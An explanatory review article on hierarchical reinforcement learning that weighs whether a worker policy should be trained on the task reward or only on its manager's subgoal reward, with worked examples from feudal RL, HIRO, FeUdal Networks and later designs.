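# Whether a worker policy should be trained on the task reward or only on its manager's subgoals

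## Managers, workers and the two kinds of reward

Hierarchical reinforcement learning trains an artificial agent by dividing its decisions between levels. In the usual two-level form, a policy called the manager sets subgoals, and a policy called the worker chooses actions meant to reach them. Designers can reward the worker only for reaching its subgoals, or also for the outcome the whole system is built to achieve. Researchers have disagreed about this choice since the early 1990s.

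### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent improves by trial and error. At each time step the agent is in some state, which for a simulated robot might be the positions and velocities of its joints. It takes an action, such as applying a torque at each joint, and the environment returns a new state and a number called the reward. A policy is the rule that turns states into actions, or into probabilities of actions. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, and learning means adjusting its parameters to increase the total reward.

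The quantity to maximise is the return, the sum of rewards over time with later rewards scaled down:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, usually a little below 1. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17, which makes the quicker route worth slightly more. The discount factor also sets how far ahead the agent effectively looks. This horizon is roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, or about 20 steps for γ = 0.95 and about 1,000 for γ = 0.999. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward matters.

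A value function gives the expected return from a state if the agent keeps following its policy. The advantage of an action is the expected return from taking that action once and then following the policy, minus the value of the state. In one of Murphy's examples, an agent stands in a column of three squares and earns 1 for stepping off the bottom end and nothing for anything else. With γ = 0.9 and the best policy, the bottom square has a value of 1 and the middle square 0.9. Stepping up from the bottom square earns nothing and leads to the middle one, so its expected return is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and its advantage is −0.19.

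Many training algorithms make actions with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. The choice of the worker's reward matters because changing which rewards go into the return can change whether training makes the same action in the same state more or less likely.

### The two-level loop

Long tasks are hard for a flat agent, one with a single policy and no manager, because useful feedback may arrive only after hundreds of well-chosen actions. *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Lee and colleagues, 2018) studied several such tasks with a simulated four-legged robot called an ant. In one of them, Ant Push, a movable block stands between the ant and its target. An ant that walks straight ahead pushes the block until the block closes off the path. To succeed, the ant must go left around the block and then push it to the right. A flat agent made almost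 no progress on these tasks.

Their two-level system, HIRO, works as follows.

1. Every c steps, the manager observes the state and issues a subgoal. In HIRO the subgoal is a desired change in the position of the ant's torso and limbs.
2. At every step, the worker observes the state and the subgoal and chooses the joint torques.
3. The environment returns a new state and the task reward, which in Ant Push is minus the distance to the target.
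4. A fixed formula computes the goal reward, which is minus the distance between the position the subgoal specified and the position the ant has reached. The worker learns from this number alone.
5. The system re-expresses the subgoal relative to the new state, so that it still refers to the same place.
6. After c steps, the system adds up the task rewards from the interval and credits the total to the manager's choice of subgoal. The manager then issues another.

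Suppose the subgoal, counting only horizontal position, is 4 units east and 3 north, a distance of 5. If the ant moves half a unit straight toward it, the goal reward for that step is −4.5 and the remaining subgoal is 3.6 east and 2.7 north. The worker therefore gets informative feedback from its first step, whether or not the subgoal was sensible. The manager faces a shorter problem, since if c is 10, it makes only 50 decisions in a 500-step episode. But the result of a subgoal depends on the worker, so the manager can only learn which subgoals work well with its current worker.

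*FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues, 2017) tests another system, FeUdal Networks, on video games. The manager produces a goal at every step, and the worker acts on the pooled goals of the last few steps. Each goal is a direction in a representation of the game that the network learns. The goal reward is the cosine similarity between that direction and the direction in which the state actually moved, averaged over a window of ten steps. It is 1 for perfect alignment and −1 for movement in the opposite direction.

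### The worker's objective

A single formula covers the main designs:

worker's objective = task return + α × goal return

The goal weight α is how much the goal reward counts when the task reward has weight 1. Vezhnevets and colleagues wrote their worker's objective this way.

Without the task term, the worker is trained only on the goal reward, which is the limit of the formula as α grows without bound. HIRO trains its worker this way, as does the original feudal scheme of Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton. In Murphy's summary, that scheme's rule of reward hiding means only the top-level manager receives the task reward.

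A positive, finite α mixes the two rewards, as in FeUdal Networks, the best-known case. *Feudal Graph Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds the task reward to the goal-following reward at each level of a deeper hierarchy. It also shifts the goal-following reward to range from 0 to 2, so that lower levels don't lose reward early in training for failing to follow commands.

With α = 0, the worker is trained only on the task reward. The standard example is option-critic, which learns a set of sub-policies, called options, and a policy that selects among them. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria et al., 2025) classifies it as a method with no option-specific objectives, since every option shares the environment's reward. Murphy describes a successor, double actor-critic, that also uses no subgoal rewards. In these systems the manager's message is closer to a label than to an instruction,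 because it can change what the worker does but nothing in the training specifies what outcome it should produce.

Values of α do not carry over from one paper to another, because they depend on the scale of both rewards. The cosine reward in FeUdal Networks lies between −1 and 1, whereas the distance used in HIRO's reward grows with the size of the subgoal. The effect of α also depends on how often each reward arrives. In a game that gives a task reward only once in several hundred steps, nearly all of the worker's feedback can come from the goal reward even when α is modest.

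The manager and worker can also discount future rewards differently. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with very rare rewards, Vezhnevets and colleagues used γ = 0.99 for the worker and 0.999 for the manager, which correspond to horizons of roughly 100 and 1,000 steps. A worker whose objective includes the task reward may therefore still give distant rewards much less weight than its manager does.

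### Reward, observation and gradients

Saying that a worker "sees the task" could mean that it receives the task reward, that its inputs include information about the task, or that its network exchanges training signals with the manager's. These are separate design decisions, and existing systems combine them differently.

HIRO's worker can observe the task but receives no reward for completing it. In the navigation tasks, the state includes the target's location, so the worker has the information it needs to walk there without the manager's direction, but its training gives it no incentive to do so. *Feudal Reinforcement Learning by Reading Manuals* (2021) describes a stricter arrangement, in which the manager reads a game's manual and the goal instruction, while the worker receives only the game state and a marker showing the current subgoal's position.

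Heess, Wayne and colleagues (2016) studied the reverse case, reward without observation, in *Learning and Transfer of Modulated Locomotor Controllers*. They trained simulated bodies, including a swimming snake and a quadruped, to move to a target, and the reward at every step was minus the distance to it. The low-level controller learned from that task reward, but its inputs covered only the body itself: joint angles, velocities and, for the quadruped, contact sensors. Only the high-level controller received the target's position, and it sent the low level a new control signal every 10 steps. Because such a worker gets information about the target's position only through the manager's signal, it has little scope to pursue the task independently, so sharing the reward gives up much less of the manager's control than it would if the worker could also observe the target.

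The third ingredient is the gradient, which the training algorithm uses to adjust each parameter of a network to improve the objective. When networks are connected, gradients can flow from one into another. Vezhnevets and colleagues blocked this flow between worker and manager, although the two share the layers that process the screen. Their worker receives task reward, but the manager learns separately which directions tend to lead to high return. They argued that training the manager through the worker's gradients would make the goals meaningless and turn them into internal variables of one large network.

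After the first stage of training, Heess and colleagues froze the low-level controller (the worker) and attached a new high-level controller (the manager) for harder tasks, such as getting a ball into a goal. The frozen worker no longer learned from any reward and still could not observe the task, but gradients passed through it to train the new manager.

If an experiment changes both the worker's reward and its gradient connections, a difference in performance cannot be attributed to the reward alone.

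### Goal-following and how to test it

Goal-following is how far the worker achieves the subgoal it was given, measured separately from task success. A system can score well on the task even though its worker ignores the subgoals and solves the task by itself, or score badly because its worker follows poor subgoals exactly.

The easiest measure to obtain is the goal return, which any system with a goal reward already computes. But it can be high even when the manager's goals follow the worker's behavior rather than guide it. In FeUdal Networks, when a stretch of play turns out better than expected, the manager's update pulls the goal toward the direction in which the agent moved. If a worker ignored its goals and played well anyway, the goals would drift toward what it was already doing, and the goal return would rise even though the goals had no effect on how the worker played.

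Researchers can avoid that problem by changing the subgoal and observing how the worker's behavior changes. Vezhnevets and colleagues did this with *Seaquest*, a game in which the player steers a submarine. They recorded the goals the manager issued during play, then gave the worker one of them for a whole episode and mapped where the submarine went. It stayed in different parts of the screen under different goals, and under one goal it surfaced for air. In a virtual water maze, they held random goals fixed for 200 steps, and the worker took distinct paths from the same starting point. Heess and colleagues similarly replaced the manager's signal with random noise. With no signal, their simulated snake swam nearly straight, and stronger noise produced more varied paths.

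Such tests show only that subgoals influence the worker, which is weaker than showing that the worker follows them. A worker could react to every change of subgoal and still not go where the subgoal pointed. In FeUdal Networks, some reaction is almost guaranteed, because the network multiplies the goal into the action probabilities in a way designed to stop the worker from ignoring it. The *Seaquest* result is more informative than a reaction alone, since the behaviours were coherent, but it consists of pictures rather than a score. A stronger test would impose a subgoal the manager would not have chosen and measure the goal return on that subgoal. Task-reward-only designs such as option-critic cannot be tested this way, because their messages specify no outcome to measure against.

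### When the two rewards disagree

In Ant Push, the ant starts 19 units from its target, and a good manager's first subgoal would be about 8 units to the left. Moving there increases the ant's distance from the target to 20.6 units, so the task reward gets worse along the way. HIRO's worker never receives the task reward, so it isn't penalized for this move.

Suppose the task reward is added to the objective of a worker that looks only one step ahead. Moving one unit forward improves the task reward by 1 and worsens the goal reward by about 0.06. Moving one unit left improves the goal reward by 1 and worsens the task reward by about 0.03. The worker goes left only if α, the weight on the goal reward, is above roughly 0.97. With any lower weight, it ignores a correct instruction and walks into the block.

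Early in training, the manager will often be wrong. Suppose it places the subgoal straight ahead. A worker trained only on the goal reward will push the block forward and shut itself out, and will keep doing so until the manager improves. A worker that also earns the task reward, and looks far enough ahead, could learn that the detour earns more reward overall and depart from the subgoal. The short-sighted worker would not help, because its task reward also favors going straight ahead.

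The task reward can therefore lead a worker to correct its manager's mistakes, but also to ignore good subgoals. Which happens more often depends on the goal weight, how far ahead the worker looks, what it can observe, and whether the manager or the worker judges better at that stage of training.

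## The case for withholding the task reward

Dayan and Hinton's *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (1992) made the original argument for training workers on subgoals alone. In their system, modelled on a fiefdom, each manager sets tasks for the sub-managers below it, rewards or punishes them, and must itself satisfy the manager above. Only the lowest level acts in the world, and each level in between is a worker to the level above and a manager to the level below. Commands are initially meaningless to the levels that receive them. Each level learns to maximise its own reward under the current command, so a command comes to mean the behaviour that is rewarded under it.

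### Reward hiding and information hiding

Under reward hiding, a sub-manager earns its reward for reaching its subgoal, even if the subgoal was a mistake, and earns nothing if it misses the subgoal, even if its actions happen to achieve its manager's goal. In Ant Push, a worker whose subgoal is to walk straight ahead would earn its reward for doing so even though this closes off the path, while a worker that ignored that subgoal and reached the target would earn nothing.

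Dayan and Hinton wanted sub-managers to learn to obey their managers and let them decide what is best at the next level up. They also expected this to help early in training, because low levels could become competent at small tasks before the system had ever achieved its highest goal.

Their companion rule, information hiding, limits the information available to each level. A sub-manager is not given the task its manager received from above, and a manager is not given the choices its sub-managers made to carry out its orders. A manager needs only the state of the system at its own level of detail, the conditions under which a task it set counts as done, and a rough measure of the effort the task took. The two rules can be applied separately. HIRO, whose worker can observe the target, keeps only the first.

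### The 1992 maze

Dayan and Hinton tested the scheme on a maze with a barrier and a hidden goal. In their illustration, which uses an 8 by 8 grid, the top level treats the whole maze as one region, the next divides it into quarters, the next into 16 regions, and the last into 64 single squares. Each manager is responsible for one region and commands the sub-managers of the four regions inside it.

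Four of the five commands order a move north, south, east or west into a neighbouring region, and the fifth, written as an asterisk, orders a search for the goal inside the current region. The top level can only order a search because it has no neighbouring regions, while the bottom level can only move because its squares are not divided any further.

The system learns by Q-learning, which estimates how well each action will turn out in each situation. These estimates, called Q values, concern path length here, and the situation at each level consists of the agent's location at that level of detail plus the command from above. At every step the system picks an action at each level from the top down, and the agent moves one square, which may also take it into a different larger region. The system then updates the Q values at each level where the agent has changed region, but only if that change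 is what the levels below were told to bring about. If a manager ordered east and the agent went south, the estimate for "east" doesn't change. In the paper's phrase, managers should learn only from "the fruits of the honest labour of sub-managers". Impossible orders, such as to search a region that does not contain the goal, need a time limit.

The main test compared the feudal system with flat Q-learning in a 32 by 32 maze over 500 learning iterations, measuring the number of steps to the goal averaged over all possible test locations. The feudal system was slower at first because many of its moves did not carry out any higher-level order and so taught the managers nothing, and because it also had to learn not to issue impossible commands. Later it became much faster than the flat learner, because a single high-level decision could send the agent straight to another part of the maze without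 a detailed search on the way. In mazes of different sizes, this crossover seemed to come sooner as the task became more complex.

Dayan and Hinton then moved the goal. The pattern was similar. The feudal system took a while to stop searching the old location, but then explored efficiently because its lower levels had already learned how to get around.

Dayan and Hinton warned that they had made little effort to tune the learning parameters and that readers should interpret the results with care. The experiment compared their feudal system with flat Q-learning, which has no hierarchy, and did not include a feudal system whose sub-managers also received the task reward. The result therefore supports the combination of levels, commands and hiding, but cannot show how much reward hiding contributed. The trained system also made some poor moves, such as going north from one square where south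 was better. Dayan and Hinton attributed these moves to how they had divided the space, and later theory studies such losses under the name of recursive optimality.

The paper also describes independent work by Jameson that tried both kinds of reward. In one of Jameson's systems, the low-level agent learned only from how far it strayed from the trajectory the high-level agent commanded. In the other, both agents received the same reward from the world, and the low-level agent also had to make its predictions depend on the high-level agent's output. Both systems learned to balance a pole for long periods, so sharing the reward already worked on at least one simple task.

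### Learning before the first task reward

A worker with a goal reward can start learning at once, even if the agent has never come near its target. To test how much the quality of this early signal matters, Nachum and colleagues replaced HIRO's subgoals, which are plain positions, with subgoals in a representation learned during training. HIRO succeeded in 99% of trials on Ant Maze, 92% on Ant Push and 66% on Ant Fall, in which the ant must push a block into a chasm and cross over it. The variant with learned subgoals scored 0% on all three. They also adapted option-critic, whose sub-policies learn from the task reward alone, and no version performed reasonably. They suggested this was partly because the task reward alone is a poor signal for learning to walk.

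These results are good evidence for giving the worker a goal reward, but they provide little evidence on whether to remove the task reward. If the task gives a reward only at the end, the task term in a mixed objective is zero until the agent first succeeds. Until then, the worker learns from the goal reward exactly as it would if the designer had withheld the task reward. The early-learning argument favors withholding the task reward over mixing it in only when that reward arrives from the start and encourages the wrong behavior, as it does in Ant Push.

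### Commands with a fixed meaning

A worker rewarded only for obeying its manager gets steadily better at going east when told "east". If it also receives the task reward and the goal lies to the north, it may learn to go north when told "east". The manager's estimate of what "east" achieves is then wrong, and it will be wrong again when the goal moves. The worker's response to a command inevitably changes while it is still learning, but under reward hiding it changes toward a fixed end point, which is obeying the command. Vezhnevets and colleagues blocked gradients between the levels for a related reason but still gave the worker task reward, which they described as a softer approach than Dayan and Hinton's complete concealment.

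Dayan returned to the idea 27 years later in *Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Ahilan and Dayan, 2019), which tests it in a game with two agents. A "speaker" can see which coloured landmark is the target but cannot move, and a "listener" can move but does not know the target. In the usual version, both receive the negative of the listener's distance from the target as their reward. In the feudal version, the speaker is the manager and keeps that reward, while the listener's reward is the negative of its distance from whichever landmark the speaker names, even if it is not the target.

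With three landmarks, the feudal pair scored −6.63 per episode and the best shared-reward method, MADDPG, scored −6.58, so withholding the reward gained nothing. With twelve landmarks, the scores were −7.79 and −15.96. With ten listeners and six landmarks, they were −8.96 and −19.80, and the second score is worse than the −18.95 an agent would have got by walking to the middle of the landmarks. The agents also learned in the order predicted in 1992. The listener first became good at reaching whatever landmark the speaker named, which made its behaviour predictable, and the speaker then learned to name the right one.

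The two systems also differed in ways other than the reward. The feudal system's designers fixed in advance which message stood for which landmark, whereas the shared-reward agents had to invent a code. The feudal speaker also held each message for eight steps. Without that, its performance fell to about MADDPG's level, although adding the same repetition to MADDPG did not help. A listener with a mixed reward could have used the same fixed code, but Ahilan and Dayan did not test one. In another task, three agents had to cover targets without bumping into each other. The workers received the collision penalties directly, and Ahilan and Dayan acknowledge that their reward hiding "was not complete".

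### Telling a bad order from bad execution

When an attempt fails, the manager's update should depend on whether the subgoal was poor or the worker carried it out badly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that in this family of methods a subgoal may be out of the worker's reach. The 1992 system discarded every step on which the lower levels had not followed their subgoals. This protects the manager's estimates but wastes experience, and it was one cause of the system's slow start in the maze.

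HIRO keeps the failed attempts and corrects the record. Its manager learns from stored experience, much of which comes from older and clumsier versions of the worker. Suppose the manager once asked for a move of 4 units east and 3 north, and the untrained ant drifted 1 unit east. The trained ant would now reach the requested position, so the old result says nothing about what that order would achieve today. HIRO replaces the stored subgoal with one that fits the current worker:

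1. It assembles ten candidates: the original subgoal, the displacement that the ant actually achieved, and eight random subgoals scattered around that displacement.
2. For each candidate, it computes the actions that the current worker would take in the recorded states.
3. It keeps the candidate for which those actions come closest to the recorded ones, measured by the sum of squared differences.

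In the example, the request in the record might now be changed to about 1 unit east, so that the record fairly describes what such a request would produce. HIRO still did quite well without the correction, but its performance dropped on the harder tasks, Ant Push and Ant Fall.

*Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (Levy, Platt and colleagues, 2017) introduced hierarchical actor-critic (HAC), which gives every level a reward of −1 until it reaches its own goal and 0 when it does. When the worker misses a subgoal, HAC rewrites the record as if the manager had set the state the worker reached as the subgoal, so the manager learns as though the worker always reached its subgoals. To keep the manager from setting impossible subgoals, HAC sometimes tests one with the worker's exploration switched off and penalises the manager if the worker misses. Two-level HAC beat HIRO on three simulated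 robotics tasks, but both methods withhold the task reward from the worker, so the result isn't evidence for or against withholding it.

Withholding the task reward can matter for credit assignment. HAC assumes that a fully trained worker will reach any subgoal within range. A worker that also earns task reward may never satisfy that assumption, because its best policy could be to ignore some subgoals it can reach. HIRO's correction makes a weaker assumption, since it uses the worker's current policy. But if the worker ignores its subgoals altogether, all ten candidate subgoals explain the recorded actions equally well, so the correction cannot choose between them.

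### Reusing skills on new tasks

After training, the feudal maze system could travel efficiently between regions even when reaching the current goal never required it. Flat Q-learning had learned only how to reach one target. Dayan and Hinton concluded that their architecture is most useful when tasks can change.

*MGHRL* (Fu, Tang and colleagues, 2019) describes a system built around this property. A simulated robot arm must push a box, slide a puck, or pick up an object and place it. The worker is rewarded only for moving the gripper to a requested position, not for success at the task, so one set of low-level policies serves every task. The manager learns from many training tasks how to adapt quickly to a new one. On unseen tasks, the system succeeded 76% of the time at pushing and 36% at sliding, against 61% and 5% for PEARL, a flat method that also learns to adapt. PEARL did better at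 picking and placing, with 98% against 92%. A shared HAC policy, whose worker was also rewarded only for reaching goals, succeeded 41% of the time at pushing, 23% at sliding, and 13% at picking and placing. Much of the benefit must therefore have come from the adaptable manager.

A worker trained on the task reward can also be reusable. The low-level controllers of Heess and colleagues learned from a task reward and still transferred to new tasks, probably partly because they could not observe the target. A general-purpose worker is also not always good enough. Nachum and colleagues trained HIRO's worker on random subgoals for two million steps and then froze it. This helped in a simple apple-gathering task, but in the harder navigation tasks it did worse than letting the worker keep learning, because different stages of those tasks call for different movements.

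### The objections that Dayan and Hinton raised

Dayan and Hinton saw that their scheme could be very inefficient, because each sub-manager must learn to satisfy every task its manager might set, including useless ones. A later result from HIRO suggests that this inefficiency occurs in practice. When Nachum and colleagues also trained the worker on past experience relabelled with random subgoals, learning sped up at first and then stalled. They suspected that the worker now had to learn to satisfy almost any conceivable goal as well as the ones its manager set. A manager that settles on sensible subgoals reduces the problem, because the worker then practises mostly what it needs.

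They also conceded that a sub-manager who knew the higher task could sometimes do better by bypassing its manager. They replied that if every sub-manager had this knowledge, each would face a state space as large as the whole problem's, and the hierarchy would lose its purpose. In the maze, each single-square move depends on which of five commands the level above gives. If the bottom level could also see the command given one level higher, it would have to learn up to 25 combinations, and each further level would multiply that number by up to five.

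This is a good argument against giving the worker more information, but it does not show that the worker should go without the task reward. A designer can add task reward to the worker's objective without adding to its inputs, so its state space stays the same size. The argument is also weaker than it was in 1992. It is strongest when a system stores a separate value for every combination of inputs, but a neural network can generalise across similar combinations, and HIRO's worker learns well while observing the full state. The case for withholding the task reward therefore has to rest mainly on keeping the meaning of subgoals fixed and on clean credit assignment for the manager.

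Dayan and Hinton considered another problem more serious. A manager that sees only regions may be unable to predict what its order will do, because the outcome can depend on details it cannot see, such as which side of a barrier the agent is on. In the worst case, this makes the task insoluble. They proposed switching to a finer view where this happens. This problem also comes from hidden information, and sharing the task reward with the worker would not let the manager see the barrier.

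### Designs of 2025 and 2026

Reward hiding remains common in systems whose subgoals are target states. *From Connectivity to Rewards* (2026) describes such systems in general as training the worker on its distance to the subgoal. Srivastava and Jerath (2026), in *S3*, also reward the worker only for closeness to its subgoal. They give the manager the task reward plus a bonus for subgoals that the current worker reaches predictably. If the worker sometimes fails to get through a narrow doorway, the manager learns to prefer a nearby hallway junction as a subgoal. The method outperformed HIRO on ant navigation tasks.

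A worker with no other reward depends heavily on the quality of its goal reward. In *Incorporating Spatial Information into Goal-Conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Graph Representations*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that straight-line distance misleads a worker when there is rarely a straight path to the subgoal. They learn a better measure of distance from a graph of the states the agent has visited and the moves between them. They add this measure to the goal reward and still give the worker no task reward.

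*SCOPE* (Lu, Seshadri and Suleman, 2025) applied the same rule to TextCraft, a text-only crafting game based on Minecraft, by training a small manager and "employee". A large language model used 50 example games to write one program that splits a game into subgoals and another that checks whether a subgoal is complete. The employee learned only from attempts that passed this check, and its inputs did not include the final item to be crafted, so the design hid information as well as reward. The manager then learned from whether the system crafted the final item. The system succeeded in 56% of games and took 3 seconds per game, compared with 52% and 164 seconds for a method that consults a language model throughout. Lu and colleagues did not test an employee that also received the final reward.

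Other recent designs fit the rule less closely. In *HERAKLES*, by Carta, Gaven and colleagues (2025), a language model manager sets goals for a small worker policy, which earns a reward specific to each goal. When the pair completes a larger task, the system also trains the worker on the whole sequence of actions, labelled with that task as its goal. Once the worker can do the task reliably, the manager can order all of it with one command. This partly answers the bypass objection, since the worker can take over the whole task without disobeying the manager. Elashaal, Hfaiedh and colleagues (2026) write in *Hierarchical Soft Actor-Critic for Sparse-Reward Long-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* that their worker learns from goal reward alone. However, their printed algorithm stores one reward per step and trains both levels on it, so it is unclear which rule produced their results.

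*Hierarchical Message-Passing Policies for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives its workers no direct access to the environment's reward. Each worker is rewarded with the advantage of its sub-manager's order, which is how much better that order was than the sub-manager's average. This literally hides the task reward but gives up half of Dayan and Hinton's rule, because a worker can be penalized for faithfully carrying out a bad order.

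*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air-Ground Delivery in Urban System* (2026) openly breaks the rule against giving the worker the task reward. Its manager decides whether a parcel should go by drone or by ground carrier, and its worker picks the vehicle. The worker earns the reward shared by the whole system, plus a bonus for using the type of vehicle its manager favoured. The order "use a drone" doesn't specify which drone, so the bonus alone would give the worker no reason to prefer a nearby drone to a distant one.

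## The case for giving the worker the task reward

A subgoal leaves some details unspecified. It may give a place without a route, or a direction without a distance, and a manager that filled in every detail would be doing the worker's job. The main argument for giving the worker the task reward is that it teaches the worker to choose these details in ways that increase that reward.

A manager's subgoals can leave much of the detail open, as they do in Director, a system that Hafner, Lee and colleagues (2022) present in *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels*. Director describes each moment of a game or simulation with 1,024 numbers. Every eight steps, its manager fills eight slots with one of eight codes each, which allows about 16.8 million subgoals, and a network expands the codes into target values for all 1,024 numbers. In the main version, the worker is rewarded only for reaching subgoals.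 Hafner and colleagues also tested a worker that earned some task reward, so that it could fill in task-specific details for which the manager may be too coarse.

Some of the detail missing from a subgoal does no harm. In a walking task, Director's manager set subgoals that showed a body leaning forward with both feet off the ground, and left the leg movements to the worker. A goal reward is enough to teach those movements because the worker needs them to reach the pose. But it cannot teach the worker about anything that affects the task reward but is missing from the subgoal.

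In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Advantage-Based Auxiliary Rewards*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2019) used a task called Ant Gather, in which a simulated ant earns 1 for each piece of food it collects and loses 1 for each bomb it touches. Suppose the subgoal is a point four units east, and two equally short routes lead there, one past a piece of food and the other over a bomb. A worker with only a goal reward has no reason to prefer either route. If it also earns the task reward, the food route is worth 2 more, for any finite goal weight α, because the goal reward is the same on both routes. Even a small share of task reward is therefore enough to make the worker choose the food route, and it follows the subgoal just as closely. Now suppose the food lies off the direct route and fetching it reduces the goal return by 1.5. The worker gains 1 in task reward and loses 1.5α in weighted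 goal reward, so it makes the detour only if α is below about 0.67.

Giving the worker the task reward lets the manager set subgoals less often. Without that reward, the manager could still steer the worker around the bomb by setting one subgoal before it and another after it, but it would have to make more decisions and would lose some of the benefit of working at a slower pace.

This argument assumes that the worker can see the bomb. In Li and colleagues' own system, the worker could not, because it received only information about the ant's body. A worker can fill in only the details it can see, and the more it sees of the task, the better it can pursue the task without its manager.

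Designers have trained the worker on the sum of a goal reward and the task reward, on the task reward alone, or on a reward based on the manager's estimate of how well the task is going.

### Adding the two rewards

In FeUdal Networks, Vezhnevets and colleagues made each goal a direction because a worker can shift the state in a given direction more reliably than it can reach an arbitrary point. The same direction can also be useful in many places, as "up" is for a swimmer who needs air. But a direction doesn't specify how far to go or what to collect or avoid on the way.

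The goal reward at step t is

goal reward = (1/c) × Σ cos(sₜ − sₜ₋ᵢ, gₜ₋ᵢ), for i from 1 to c

where s is the learned representation of the state, g is the goal and c is 10. For each of the last ten goals, the formula compares the goal's direction with the agent's movement since the manager issued it. If five of those comparisons give perfect alignment and five give a right angle, the reward is 0.5.

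The worker maximises R + αRᴵ, the task return plus the weighted goal return. Klissarov and colleagues mention only the cosine reward when they describe the worker, which makes the system look like full reward hiding.

The training algorithm combines the two returns into one advantage, with the goal's part multiplied by α. If an action has an advantage of 0.3 for the task and −0.4 for the goal, then with α = 0.5 the total is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, and training makes the action more likely. With α = 1 the total is −0.1, and training makes it less likely. Vezhnevets and colleagues drew α at random between 0 and 1 for each training run and clipped every game reward to between −1 and 1. Scoring a point therefore counts for at least as much as one step of perfect alignment, but the worker can earn the alignment reward at every step.

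The separate discount factors limit how much of the task the worker pursues independently of the manager's goals. In most of the Atari games, the worker's discount was 0.95 and the manager's was 0.95 or 0.99. A reward 100 steps away therefore counts for about 0.6% of its value in the worker's return, and about 37% in the manager's when the manager's discount is 0.99. The worker learns to take nearby rewards, and distant rewards affect it mainly through the manager's goals. This suits a worker that is given the task reward to help it with details.

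A worker with its own source of task reward might learn to disregard its goals, so Vezhnevets and colleagues built the network to make that difficult:

1. The network adds up the last ten goals.
2. A linear map, φ, turns the sum into a vector w of 16 numbers.
3. From the screen and its own memory, the worker computes a matrix U with one row of 16 numbers for each possible action.
4. Multiplying U by w gives each action a score, and a standard function turns the scores into probabilities.

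The map φ has no bias, so it adds no constant to its output. If it had one, training could set the rest of φ to zero and leave w fixed, and the worker could then play any strategy through U alone, with no influence from the manager. As it is, setting φ to zero makes w zero, so every action gets the same score and the agent plays at random. Vezhnevets and colleagues conclude that the goal always influences the final policy, because w can never be a constant other than zero.

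That influence can still be slight. Each goal is a vector of length 1. Suppose that in some game every goal has a component between 0.8 and 1 along one shared direction. The sum of ten goals then has a component between 8 and 10 along it. If φ keeps only that component, w always points the same way and its length varies by at most a quarter. The manager could then make the worker's choices slightly more or less random, but could not change which action the worker prefers. The design does not rule this out, because φ learns from the worker's own training signal. Since φ has no bias, the worker cannot ignore the goals completely, but the incentive to follow them has to come from the goal reward.

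The manager's learning rule also allows for a worker that doesn't follow its goals exactly. It assumes that the agent's direction of movement over the next ten steps is random but clustered around the goal, with a probability proportional to e raised to the cosine of the angle between them. Movement exactly along the goal is then only about 7.4 times as likely as movement in the opposite direction. The goal reward trains the worker to fit this model, and the task reward can pull it away. Because its learning rule allows for some deviation, this manager can handle a mixed reward better than a manager whose updates assume that the worker reaches every subgoal, as in hierarchical actor-critic.

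Mattes, Schlosser and Herbrich (2023), in *Hieros*, used a similar sum in a hierarchy of three levels. Each level learns a model of how the game unfolds and practises on trajectories that this model predicts. A subgoal is a target state, and it stands for four steps of the level below. The reward is

r = task reward + 0.3 × goal reward + 0.1 × novelty reward

The novelty reward measures a network's error in reconstructing the current state after compressing it, which tends to be larger for unfamiliar states. It encourages exploration and does not depend on whether a level follows its subgoals. The system estimates future returns separately for each of the three rewards. The policy at each level also receives the predicted task reward as an input, so the lowest level has information about when the task reward is coming as well as earning it. In a game with frequent task rewards, Mattes and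 colleagues saw the lowest level treat its subgoals "more like a hint".

Mattes and colleagues took their goal reward from Director. There, it is the dot product of the subgoal and the state, divided by m², where m is the length of the longer vector. This reward is 1 only if the two vectors match in direction and length, and a state that points the same way as the subgoal but is half as long earns 0.5. The formula printed in *Hieros* divides by m only once, so the reward grows with the size of the vectors. If the code follows that formula, the weight of 0.3 understates the subgoal's influence whenever the longer vector is longer than 1.

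*Feudal Graph Reinforcement Learning*, by Marzi and colleagues, divides a simulated body among many workers, roughly one for each limb, with sub-managers above them for larger parts such as a leg. The goal rewards are

worker: cos(g, s′ − s) + 1

sub-manager: cos(g, h′) + 1

Here g combines the goals from the level above, s and s′ are the limb's state before and after the step, and h′ is the sub-manager's summary of the new state of the limbs below it. A worker is therefore rewarded for moving in the commanded direction, and a sub-manager for bringing its part of the body into a commanded condition. The system averages the goal rewards across each level and adds the task reward, which in these tasks depends on how far the body travels. It adds the task reward because sub-managers trained only on the goal reward can settle on poor behaviour.

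In tasks where an episode ends when the body falls, the 1 added to each goal reward has the side effect of rewarding the worker for every step it stays upright, whatever the command was. The total can reach 1,000 in a full episode. Part of the goal reward is therefore a reward for balance, which these tasks also require.

In another test, Marzi and colleagues' system had to label the nodes of a network so that each community had its own label, and it received a task reward only at the end. They set the worker's goal reward to (cosine − 0.5)/50, which lies between −0.01 and 0.01 per step and adds up to at most 0.5 over a 50-step episode. This made it comparable in size to the main terms of the task reward. Scaling the goal reward this way has the same effect as choosing α.

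| Source | Goal reward | Goal weight α |
|---|---|---|
| Vezhnevets and colleagues | Cosine between goals and movement, averaged over ten steps | Random, from 0 to 1 |
| Mattes and colleagues | Similarity of state and subgoal | 0.3 |
| *Feudal Graph Reinforcement Learning*, simulated bodies | Cosine plus 1 | 1 |
| Hafner and colleagues, version with task reward | Similarity of state and subgoal | 2 |

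The last value is 2 because Hafner and colleagues weighted the goal return at 1 and the task return at 0.5. The weights are hard to compare because the rewards have different scales, but there is no standard balance yet.

### Using the task reward alone

If the worker learns from the task reward anyway, a designer might drop the goal reward. The designer then doesn't need to choose a space of subgoals or a measure of distance within it. Klissarov and colleagues consider this freedom from human-designed objectives the main strength of the approach.

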